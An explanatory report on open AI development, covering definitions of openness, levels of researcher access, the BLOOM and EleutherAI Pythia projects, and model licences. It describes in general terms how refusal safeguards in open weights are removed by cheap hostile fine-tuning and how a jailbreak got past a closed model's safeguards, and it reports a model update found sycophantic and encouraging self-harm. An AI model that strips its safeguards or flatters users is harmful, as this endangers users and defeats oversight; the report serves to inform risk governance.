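# Open and collaborative AI development: governance, benefits for safety research, and the risks of unrestricted release

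## What "open" means for an AI model, and why release cannot be undone

Open AI development means building AI models and publishing some or all of what went into them, so that people outside the developing organisation can run, study and change the models. Some companies do this, as do open collaboratives, in which universities, non-profits, public bodies or volunteers build and publish a model together. The BigScience collaboration made the language model BLOOM in this way. What counts as "open" varies widely between projects, which affects what researchers can learn from a model and what its makers can still do if it turns out to be dangerous.

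### How developers make a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, divides its development into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, clean it, delete duplicates and sometimes filter out harmful content. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant.

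Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, to do better in a field such as radiology, or to refuse requests for help with a crime. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again on other data to add abilities or remove the refusals. This is cheap compared with training the base model, which the developer has already done by the time of release.

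Last, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A company that publishes weights releases the model without the rest of the system.

Every stage of building a model produces something the developer could publish: the dataset and the code that cleaned it, the training code, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), the final weights, the code for running them, test results and documentation.

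### From closed interface to fully open

Closed models are at one end. Outsiders can use them only through an interface the developer controls. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026. The public can use it but not download it. Developers of closed models also tend to disclose little about how the models are built. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the launch of the earlier Fable 5, lists that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

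Structured access means giving chosen people defined kinds of access to a model without publishing its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an example in which one underlying model is offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

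Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, is a current example. Z.AI used a staged release, widening access in steps with tests between them, before it published the weights.

A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, did this with Olmo 3. The release includes the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

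### Why "open source" is often the wrong term

People commonly call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the term means that the source code is available under a licence that lets people use it as they like. Most downloadable models don't meet that definition because their developers withhold the training code and data, and many have restrictive licences. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and only the code for running them, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count them as open source. Critics call this loose use of "open" "openwashing".

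In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition, one of the two most influential attempts to define openness in AI more precisely. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

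The most disputed part of the definition has been that it accepts a description of some training data in place of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that privacy law protects medical records, copyright law may permit training on a text but not passing it on, and material in the public domain in one country may not be so in another. The definition therefore sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally reshare. They must say where to get public data, and data that others can obtain or buy. They must describe data that nobody can share closely enough that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

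Opponents answer that training data works like source code, since the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats the disagreement as unresolved. For safety research, the opponents seem to have the stronger argument. A researcher can learn from a description of the training data what kind of text a model was trained on, but cannot search that description for the passage behind a particular answer.

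The Model Openness Framework takes a different approach. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate completeness (which parts a developer releases) from openness (whether the licences on those parts permit free use). They list 17 components and sort them into three classes, each of which includes the one before:

- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
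- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science": also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a detailed research paper and the intermediate checkpoints.

A release loses its class if a required component has a restrictive licence, and a release that misses Class III does not count as open. BigScience published far more about its model, BLOOM, than most companies do about theirs, but the licence restricts use, so BLOOM does not qualify and White and colleagues call it "source-available". Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative reached much the same view, judging that BLOOM would probably pass with different legal terms. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the OLMo models passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed.

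The two schemes do not match exactly. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 without its training data, rates Class III under the framework and would not meet the definition. The definition does not require the full dataset, but it does require the data-preparation code, which White and colleagues require only for Class I. A developer who says "open source" may therefore mean any of several things, and "open-weight" or "fully open" is more precise.

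### What an outside researcher can do at each level

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the terms auditors use for levels of access, which come from software security. With black-box access, a researcher can only write inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the signals inside the network as it runs), the gradients (which show how changes to the weights would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is anything in between. Separately, the paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

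Most current third-party evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This seriously limits safety work, because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still contain the answers, and a few hours of fine-tuning could make it give them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that testing only inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

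| Task | Closed interface | Structured access | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes, often with fewer blocks | Yes, unobserved | Yes, unobserved |
| Inspect its internals | No | If the agreement covers it | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Sometimes, through the developer's interface | If the agreement covers it | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain it from the start | No | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |
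| Trace behaviour to training data | No | If the developer shares the data | No | Yes |

The last two rows separate open weights from full openness. With the training data, a researcher can check whether a test question was in it, or whether a model's false answer came from a particular source. Intermediate checkpoints let a researcher find when in training an ability appeared. Retraining may not reproduce the original model exactly. The Open Source Initiative concedes that even a system's creators find a training run hard to repeat reliably, and a presentation of the framework at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, promised users of a Class I release only a "similar model".

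Developers can give researchers deep access to a model without publishing its weights. They can let researchers run any process they like on the model while preventing them from copying its parameters, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access for evaluators, with white-box access and comprehensive information at the highest level. The research case for open weights therefore also assumes that developers will not grant such access widely enough, or will grant it only to people they like. This is plausible, because under structured access the developer picks the researchers and can end the arrangement, whereas a university that has downloaded a model can keep working on it without anyone's permission.

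### What the developer loses on release

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights and apply others around them, but a downloaded copy includes only those in the weights.

The second kind includes most of what closed developers rely on. They monitor use for signs of abuse and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. They also check customers' identities, ban accounts and, if need be, withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's own computers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch it off. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies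 for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* assigns part of the monitoring and enforcement to the websites that host models and the businesses that build on them. But these parties can see only the users who come to them, not somebody running a model at home.

A developer can withdraw or change a closed model for all its users, but it loses that control over copies of an open-weight model once people download them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face alone at over three million a month. In 2026 a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past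 safeguards, prompted US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic withdrew both models and brought Fable back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Z.AI could write an equally good classifier for its open-weight model GLM-5.3, but it could not make anyone with a copy install it.

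Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere, quite possibly in another country. A developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back an open one, so it needs nearly all the evidence about a model's dangers before release.

The safeguards that remain in a model's weights are its training to refuse and the absence of whatever it never learned. Refusal training is weak against people who hold the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams attack them. A defence that lasted for thousands of steps might still be broken within minutes, for tens of dollars. Data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training so the model never learns it, holds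 up better, and Tse and colleagues count it among the most durable defences available. But it doesn't stop a user from giving the model a textbook and asking questions about it.

The contrast between open and closed models needs some qualification. The largest open-weight models require costly hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps many people from misusing them, but one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified version for everyone else. Closed models are also vulnerable, since users can jailbreak them or undo their refusals through fine-tuning services, and thieves could take the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Permanence also has a research benefit, because a scientist can keep an open-weight model to repeat an experiment in five years, while no provider of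 a closed model promises to keep the same model available that long.

How much harm a release does depends partly on how much the model offers that people could not already get. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Suppose a swindler can carry out six of the ten steps in a fraud with a search engine and last year's models, and a newly published model makes a seventh possible. The marginal risk of the release comes only from that seventh step. But next year's release will be measured against a baseline of seven, so risk can build up through small increases. OECD's *AI openness* compares this weakness in the concept to the slowly boiled frog. Scholars also still disagree about how to measure marginal risk.

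These judgements matter more now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A volunteer collaboration, a publicly funded institute and a company answer to different people, but each has to decide before it releases the weights. The main questions in the cases that follow are who decides what to release, on what evidence, and with what power to act afterwards.

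## BLOOM: a volunteer collaboration on a public supercomputer

BigScience was a research collaboration of mostly unpaid volunteers that ran from early 2021 to mid-2022. It produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained on text in 46 human languages. At the time, companies built most models of this size and often kept them from the public. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience began.

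### How the project began

The project grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing AI models, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are the French public bodies that provide and operate the Jean Zay supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, recount that the three discussed what AI researchers could do with Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 graphics processors and soon settled on training a very large language model. They objected that companies trained existing models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be harmed.

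Hugging Face and language researchers in France applied for a grant of computing time, naming openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. GENCI awarded the grant, and the founders then invited others to join.

More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues traced direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them (about 30%). Contributors whose location was known lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports 66 nations and 250 organisations. The country counts may differ because Akiki and colleagues included only traceable contributors and counted them by where they lived.

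Participants organised themselves into working groups, each with its own chairs. The project planned 10 groups and ended with 30. Some chose the model's design or ran the training, and others collected data, wrote tests or studied the law. Thirty legal scholars met for a week to examine how different countries' laws applied to language models. A few groups, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, grew into projects of their own.

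### How BigScience made decisions

BigScience planned from the start to release its model publicly, so its participants argued about what data to train it on and on what terms people could use it, rather than whether to publish it.

BLOOM's volunteers wrote an ethical charter to guide their choices. The charter takes a pluralist view of values, in which people may rank inclusivity, openness or responsibility differently without treating any of them as unimportant. Volunteers debated the text in meetings every two weeks and in written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire left less room to argue over single points, but it reached people who had no time for the meetings.

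Other decisions were made by consensus. Before moving ahead, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. Most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could take part. By default, all registered participants could read the working documents.

Making decisions by consensus was hard to fit to a supercomputer's schedule. The grant fixed when the processors would be available, and therefore when the training data had to be ready. Ideally the volunteers would have set the rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned them, but they had to do much of this at the same time. Volunteers did most of BigScience's work, but when a deadline approached without a decision, the founding institutions, chiefly Hugging Face, often used their own resources to get the work done. Hugging Face also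 supplied one full-time and one part-time programme manager. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without this help.

The collaboration also had no legal entity, because its organisers decided that setting one up would take too long. Staying informal let company employees join without a lengthy approval process, though some firms' lawyers were reluctant to let staff work with a body that had no legal status. BigScience could not pay its contributors or buy licences for data. In a survey at the end, most of the participants' suggestions were for more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier, but only 24 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence.

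### Choosing and governing the training data

BLOOM's training dataset, ROOTS, combines 498 smaller datasets into 1.61 terabytes of text. Many earlier developers had scraped the web and filtered the results automatically. Le Scao and colleagues point out that in one earlier dataset, a list of blocked words meant to remove pornography also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. BigScience instead wanted people who knew each language to choose the sources.

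The volunteers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to select its sources and guide the processing. Participants then helped catalogue 252 sources at a series of hackathons, some run with Masakhane, a network for research on African languages.

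This was still not enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so BigScience took 38% of the dataset from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. Fluent speakers set the filters for their own languages. The filters were meant to catch spam and garbled text, leaving judgements about content to the people choosing sources. The data team also removed near-duplicates and stripped identifying details, such as social security numbers, from the web pages, where it saw the greatest privacy risk.

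BigScience asked some data owners directly for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. It kept the sources separate until late in the process to respect each one's terms. One working group designed an international organisation through which data owners and hosts could govern shared text over the long term, but BigScience did not have time to establish it before training. BigScience could publish 223 of the 498 datasets, so BLOOM was nearly, but not fully, open. Researchers who needed the other datasets could apply for access.

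The number of languages in ROOTS makes the dataset look more balanced than it is. English makes up about 30% of it, while all the Niger-Congo languages together make up 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly 0.025%. For Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, the dataset contains about 170 kilobytes, the length of a novella. Communities could add languages, but that did not ensure there was enough digital text in those languages to train on.

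### The training run

BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay over about three and a half months in 2022. Le Scao and colleagues give these figures:

| Measure | BLOOM |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion |
| Languages | 46 natural, 13 programming |
| Tokens (words or pieces of words) processed | 366 billion |
| Processors | 384 Nvidia A100s, plus spares |
| Computing time | 1,082,990 hours |
| Electricity | 433 megawatt-hours |
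| Emissions from that electricity | 25 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
| Emissions including hardware manufacture and idle machines | 81 tonnes |

ROOTS holds about 341 billion tokens. During training, other researchers published revised estimates of how much text a model of a given size needs, so BigScience trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens of repeated data.

An earlier trial with a 104-billion-parameter model had failed, and the engineers could not recover it. They suspected the number format, which could not represent very large values. The newer A100 processors supported a format with a wider range. The final run used that format and had only one sudden jump in error, from which the model quickly recovered. One or two processors failed each week, and software faults stopped the work for a few hours at a time. The team published its log of these problems, which was useful to others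 because few developers of large models had described theirs.

The French grant paid for the computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the final run would have cost a little over $2 million. That run produced about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, and trial runs and tests produced the rest, so the total computing cost might have been nearer $6 million, excluding the volunteers' time. Training BLOOM took somewhat more electricity than training OPT, a Meta model of the same size, which took 324 megawatt-hours. But OPT's electricity caused 70 tonnes of emissions, compared with 25 for BLOOM's, because France gets most of its power from nuclear plants.

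### What the licence forbids

BigScience wanted anyone to be able to use BLOOM, but its members worried that some people would misuse it, so they chose a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) had proposed such licences to set legally enforceable limits on how AI software and code are used. BigScience applied the RAIL only to the model and published BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence.

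The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), lets people use, change and share BLOOM free of charge except for 13 purposes. Users may not:

- break any law, or exploit or harm children;
- spread falsehoods in order to harm people, or personal information that could harm someone;
- harass, defame or impersonate others;
- publish the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it;
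- discriminate against people over legally protected characteristics, or harm them on the basis of their behaviour or predicted personality;
- manipulate people by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability;
- leave decisions that damage someone's legal rights entirely to the model;
- give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- generate information for use in the courts, policing, immigration or asylum, such as a prediction that someone will commit a crime.

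Some of these rules target malicious users. Others, such as the ban on medical advice, also guard against well-meaning people relying on a model that makes mistakes. None of the rules names weapons or hacking, so only the general rule against breaking the law would cover them. This omission reflects what people feared from language models in 2022.

Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version must include the same restrictions in their own terms and give recipients a copy of the licence. For example, a company that fine-tunes BLOOM into a customer-service chatbot must bind its customers to all 13 restrictions, even if they only use the chatbot over the internet. Under the licence, a separate model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM also counts as a derivative.

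### Who could enforce it

The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". Since BigScience had no legal entity, it is hard to say who would bring a case. One clause reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A company could enforce such a clause for a model on its own servers, but BigScience had no means of reaching a copy on somebody else's computer.

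In August 2022 the licence's drafters published a near-identical version, Open RAIL-M, for use with other models. The accompanying Q&A, in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever releases the model.

This second licence requires people who pass on a model to make the restrictions enforceable. The most important question is who could enforce them, and the lawyer Kyle Mitchell could not tell from the wording (*Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, 2023). If a company adapts a BigScience model and a customer uses the result to harass someone, the victim, BigScience or the company might each have a claim, or might not. It is also unclear whether the company would have to act against its customer. In Mitchell's view, a stronger licence would oblige developers to enforce the terms and report suspected abuse, and would let victims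 sue.

Even a better-drafted licence may be hard to enforce. A licence normally works because the licensor owns a copyright and can refuse permission to copy. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable under American law, because they are functional numbers produced by a training procedure. A developer could still try to enforce the terms as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and some American courts will not enforce one that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had tried to enforce such terms beyond suspending some accounts. They note that people were openly using Stable Diffusion, an image model with similar restrictions, to make sexual images of others without consent. No licensor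 had pursued the operators of websites that did this with open models, but the San Francisco City Attorney sued them under public law.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people who intend harm will ignore a licence. The RAIL Initiative accepts that restrictions may not stop misuse, but argues that the possibility of enforcement is a deterrent. Mitchell partly agrees, since a credible legal threat does influence people who can be found and have something to lose. This suggests that the licence had most effect on established companies and institutions, and very little on anonymous users. Although it would not deter a fraudster, it might usefully keep a hospital supplier from selling BLOOM as a diagnostic tool.

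Supporters also argue that a ready-made licence gave researchers without lawyers another option. These researchers often had to choose between releasing a model with no conditions and not releasing it at all, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. The licence could also reflect the weaknesses of a particular model, which general legislation does badly, and apply before legislators had acted. These are good reasons to write down a model's intended limits, but they don't show that anyone observes those limits. A year later, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), McDuff and several of the same co-authors conceded that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking".

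Another objection, this one of principle, is that the restrictions conflict with the freedom to use software for any purpose. That conflict kept BLOOM outside the formal definitions of openness. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in 2026 the foundation, which campaigns for software users' freedom, called RAILs "nonfree and unethical". The licences' supporters acknowledge the conflict but think discouraging harm justifies some loss of freedom. The RAIL Initiative tells users with a harmless purpose that falls under a ban to ask the licensor for an exception, though with BLOOM it is again unclear whom to ask.

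Many developers adopted the idea, though open-source licences remained far more common. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues found RAILs on 41,700 models on Hugging Face, or 24% of those with a licence. In the 2025 count, the share was 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licences. Because the total number of licensed models had grown, this still implies nearly twice as many RAIL models as before, if the two counts are comparable. Some prominent developers moved away from restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, attached restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

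### How good BLOOM was, and what researchers learned

BLOOM's results are now only of historical interest. On HELM, a broad set of English tests, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020 and less accurate than OPT or OpenAI's newer models. It was among the best models for fairness, and its English output was slightly more toxic than average. It solved 15.5% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, while a much smaller OpenAI model specialised in code solved 28.8%.

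BLOOM did better across languages. On a test that scores translations by their overlap with a human version, it scored 45.0 from English into French, compared with 42.0 for a small model built only for translation. It also summarised texts in several languages better than OPT. But its translations from Swahili into Yoruba scored 1.3, a nearly useless result that reflects how little African-language data ROOTS contained.

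Releasing BLOOM probably added little risk, mainly because the model could do little that existing models could not. If it had been able to help with a serious cyberattack, its licence would have been weak protection, because BigScience had little means to enforce it.

The project produced at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS. In one line of work, volunteers wrote more than 2,000 prompts for some 170 existing datasets and fine-tuned a model called T0 on them. T0 outperformed models over ten times its size on tasks it had not been trained on. BigScience then used a multilingual version of the method to turn BLOOM into BLOOMZ, which did much better than BLOOM at tasks for which it had no worked examples.

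Researchers also trained simple classifiers on BLOOM's internal signals to test whether they contained grammatical information, such as whether a noun was singular or plural. Such experiments need white-box access. A version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters generally did as well as the full model on this test, or better. Other studies measured stereotypes in English and French and estimated the whole project's carbon emissions. This work helped establish methods for examining large models, though it had little to do with deception or dangerous abilities, which later became central to safety research.

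### BigCode, and why volunteers have not repeated the feat

BigCode, the main successor, had the narrower aim of building models for writing software. Hugging Face led it with the software company ServiceNow, and its best-known model is StarCoder. BigCode drew its training data largely from code under permissive licences and let programmers check whether their work was in the dataset and ask for its removal. This opt-out gives individuals a say that they did not have over most of the web text in ROOTS, but they have to find out that their work was included and then object. Opting out also cannot remove code from a model already trained on it.

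BigCode kept the use restrictions and gave them a firmer legal basis. Its licence, also in ScanCode LicenseDB, makes compliance "a condition to the grants", so a user who breaks the restrictions can lose permission to use the model. However, if copyright doesn't cover model weights, users may not need that permission. Developers who share a modified version may choose their own terms if BigCode's restrictions still apply.

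No volunteer effort organized like BigScience has since trained a leading model. Lack of computing power is probably the main reason, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists it among the chief constraints on community-run AI. BLOOM's 384 processors are a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs today, and even all of Jean Zay as it stood in 2021 would fall far short. A grant large enough to train such a model would be a major public expense, and it is hard to imagine a government entrusting it to an informal group with no legal entity or paid staff. Slow decisions would also do more harm now that a model can fall behind within months.

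Volunteers have also had less need to train large models from scratch since companies began publishing strong weights. Linåker and colleagues find that most collaboration on open models now happens after release, when people fine-tune and test a model someone else built. This is much cheaper and suits part-time contributors, but the original developer still chooses the training data and decides whether to release the model.

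## EleutherAI: open models built for safety research

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It published some of the first large language models that anyone could download, then turned to smaller models designed for experiments on how models learn. Its work is a good test of the claim that safety research needs open weights and open training data.

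### From a chat server to an institute

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a Discord server in July 2020. They wanted to make an open reproduction of GPT-3, a model OpenAI had described without releasing the weights. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its own methods, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

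OpenAI hadn't published its training data either, so the volunteers assembled the Pile, a large collection of English text, and described it in a paper on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced a collaboration with CoreWeave, a company that rents out processors. They released the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022. According to EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the world's largest open-source language model. Members also contributed to BLOOM.

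In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute. It explained that most contributors could not keep up advanced research alongside a full-time job, and that many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded their own organisations. Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an AI alignment company, though Leahy joined the institute's board. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took charge.

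Unlike BigScience, the institute had a legal form that let it employ people and accept grants. It kept the Discord server public, and staff, volunteers and outside collaborators work together there. Anyone can follow the discussion, but EleutherAI asks people who are still learning about the field mainly to observe.

The institute's first funders included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the processor-rental firms CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva and the investor Nat Friedman, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network later gave grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put the annual budget at under $3 million and reported that Biderman turned down a venture capitalist who promised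 to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status. Companies have hired away EleutherAI's employees for three or four times their pay. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

EleutherAI is independent of the large AI developers but has relied on other companies in the industry for computing power. Stability AI supplied it for EleutherAI's best-known research models, and CoreWeave donated processors for later work. Public supercomputers have provided some of the rest.

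### Why EleutherAI published its models

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues mainly that some safety research is possible only with a large trained model. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, needs the model's weights. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers cannot study them in small ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the founders thought models of its size were safe enough to publish. They also thought researchers should study such models before more dangerous ones arrived.

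EleutherAI also argued that withholding a model like GPT-3 would achieve little. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper describing it, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by enlarging a known design. The group expected the most dangerous actors to be well funded and able to train their own models. It also thought society needed defences against propaganda and spam in any case, and that restricting language models would only delay building those defences.

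*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a plausible range of one to six months, and Meta would have finished its much larger OPT model only about two weeks sooner. These are one analyst's estimates, but they fit the founders' view that secrecy does little to slow a well-funded developer. According to the same paper, publishing a model's weights also speeds up work on getting more out of that model, a drawback missing from the founders' argument.

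The founders would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is over 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the example gives little guidance on models between those sizes. Their argument for release was about the marginal risk of a particular model at a particular time.

By 2023 other organisations were publishing large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to train its own to study them. But researchers still lacked a set of models whose whole training they could examine.

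### Pythia: a set of models for studying training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed Pythia, a family of 16 language models, as a tool for scientific research. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

Every model within a Pythia set was trained on the same text in the same order. Published models normally differ in size, data, design and training settings, so researchers cannot tell which of these caused a difference in behaviour. With Pythia, a difference between the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models almost certainly comes from size. The designers sometimes gave up performance to keep the models comparable. For example, they used one internal layout for all sizes, although other developers had advised against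 it for small models. The Pythia models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model. One holds the untrained weights, ten come from the first 512 training steps, when a model changes fastest, and the other 143 follow at intervals of 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. In earlier model families, the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in GPT-Neo, eight in BLOOM and two in OPT. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a model processed at each step, so researchers can list all the text it had been trained on at any checkpoint.

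These records allow an experiment that would be impossible with the weights alone. For models of four sizes, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and retrained from there. On a test of whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical gender, the bias fell in every retrained model, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it reversed. Because the original and retrained models were trained on the same text in the same order apart from the pronouns, the pronouns must have caused the change.

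Another experiment tracked whether models answer trivia questions better when their training text mentions the subject more often. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show this pattern after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. Smaller models largely did not show it.

### How memorisation develops during training

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which raises privacy and copyright concerns. A developer might hope to prevent this by choosing when sensitive text appears in training. Several of Pythia's designers expected a model to memorise more of the text from late in training, because it would have had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge.

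To test this, Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of every sequence in the training data and classed a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then split the sequences into batches of 512, in training order, and counted the memorised ones in each batch.

If order makes no difference, memorised sequences should turn up independently and at a steady average rate. The counts would then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of finding exactly *n* memorised sequences in a batch is

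λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

where λ is the average number per batch. With an average of two, for example, about 14% of batches would contain none and 27% would contain one. If the model memorised more of what it read late, early batches would contain too few and late ones too many, and the counts would spread more widely than the formula predicts.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the counts fitted a Poisson distribution very closely, with and without duplicates in the data. A developer therefore cannot protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it at the beginning, so that the developer can check an early checkpoint for problems before paying for the rest of the run.

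The result depends on a particular definition of memorisation. The researchers chose a length of 32 tokens more or less arbitrarily, because trying every reasonable length would have taken about as much computation as retraining all the models. Anyone can repeat the test with another length, since the models, the training data and its order are all public.

Other researchers have used Pythia for interpretability. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for instance, applies topology, the mathematics of shape, to the patterns inside a language model. It uses Pythia's checkpoints to follow how those patterns developed in each layer during training.

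### Deep Ignorance: filtering out hazardous biology

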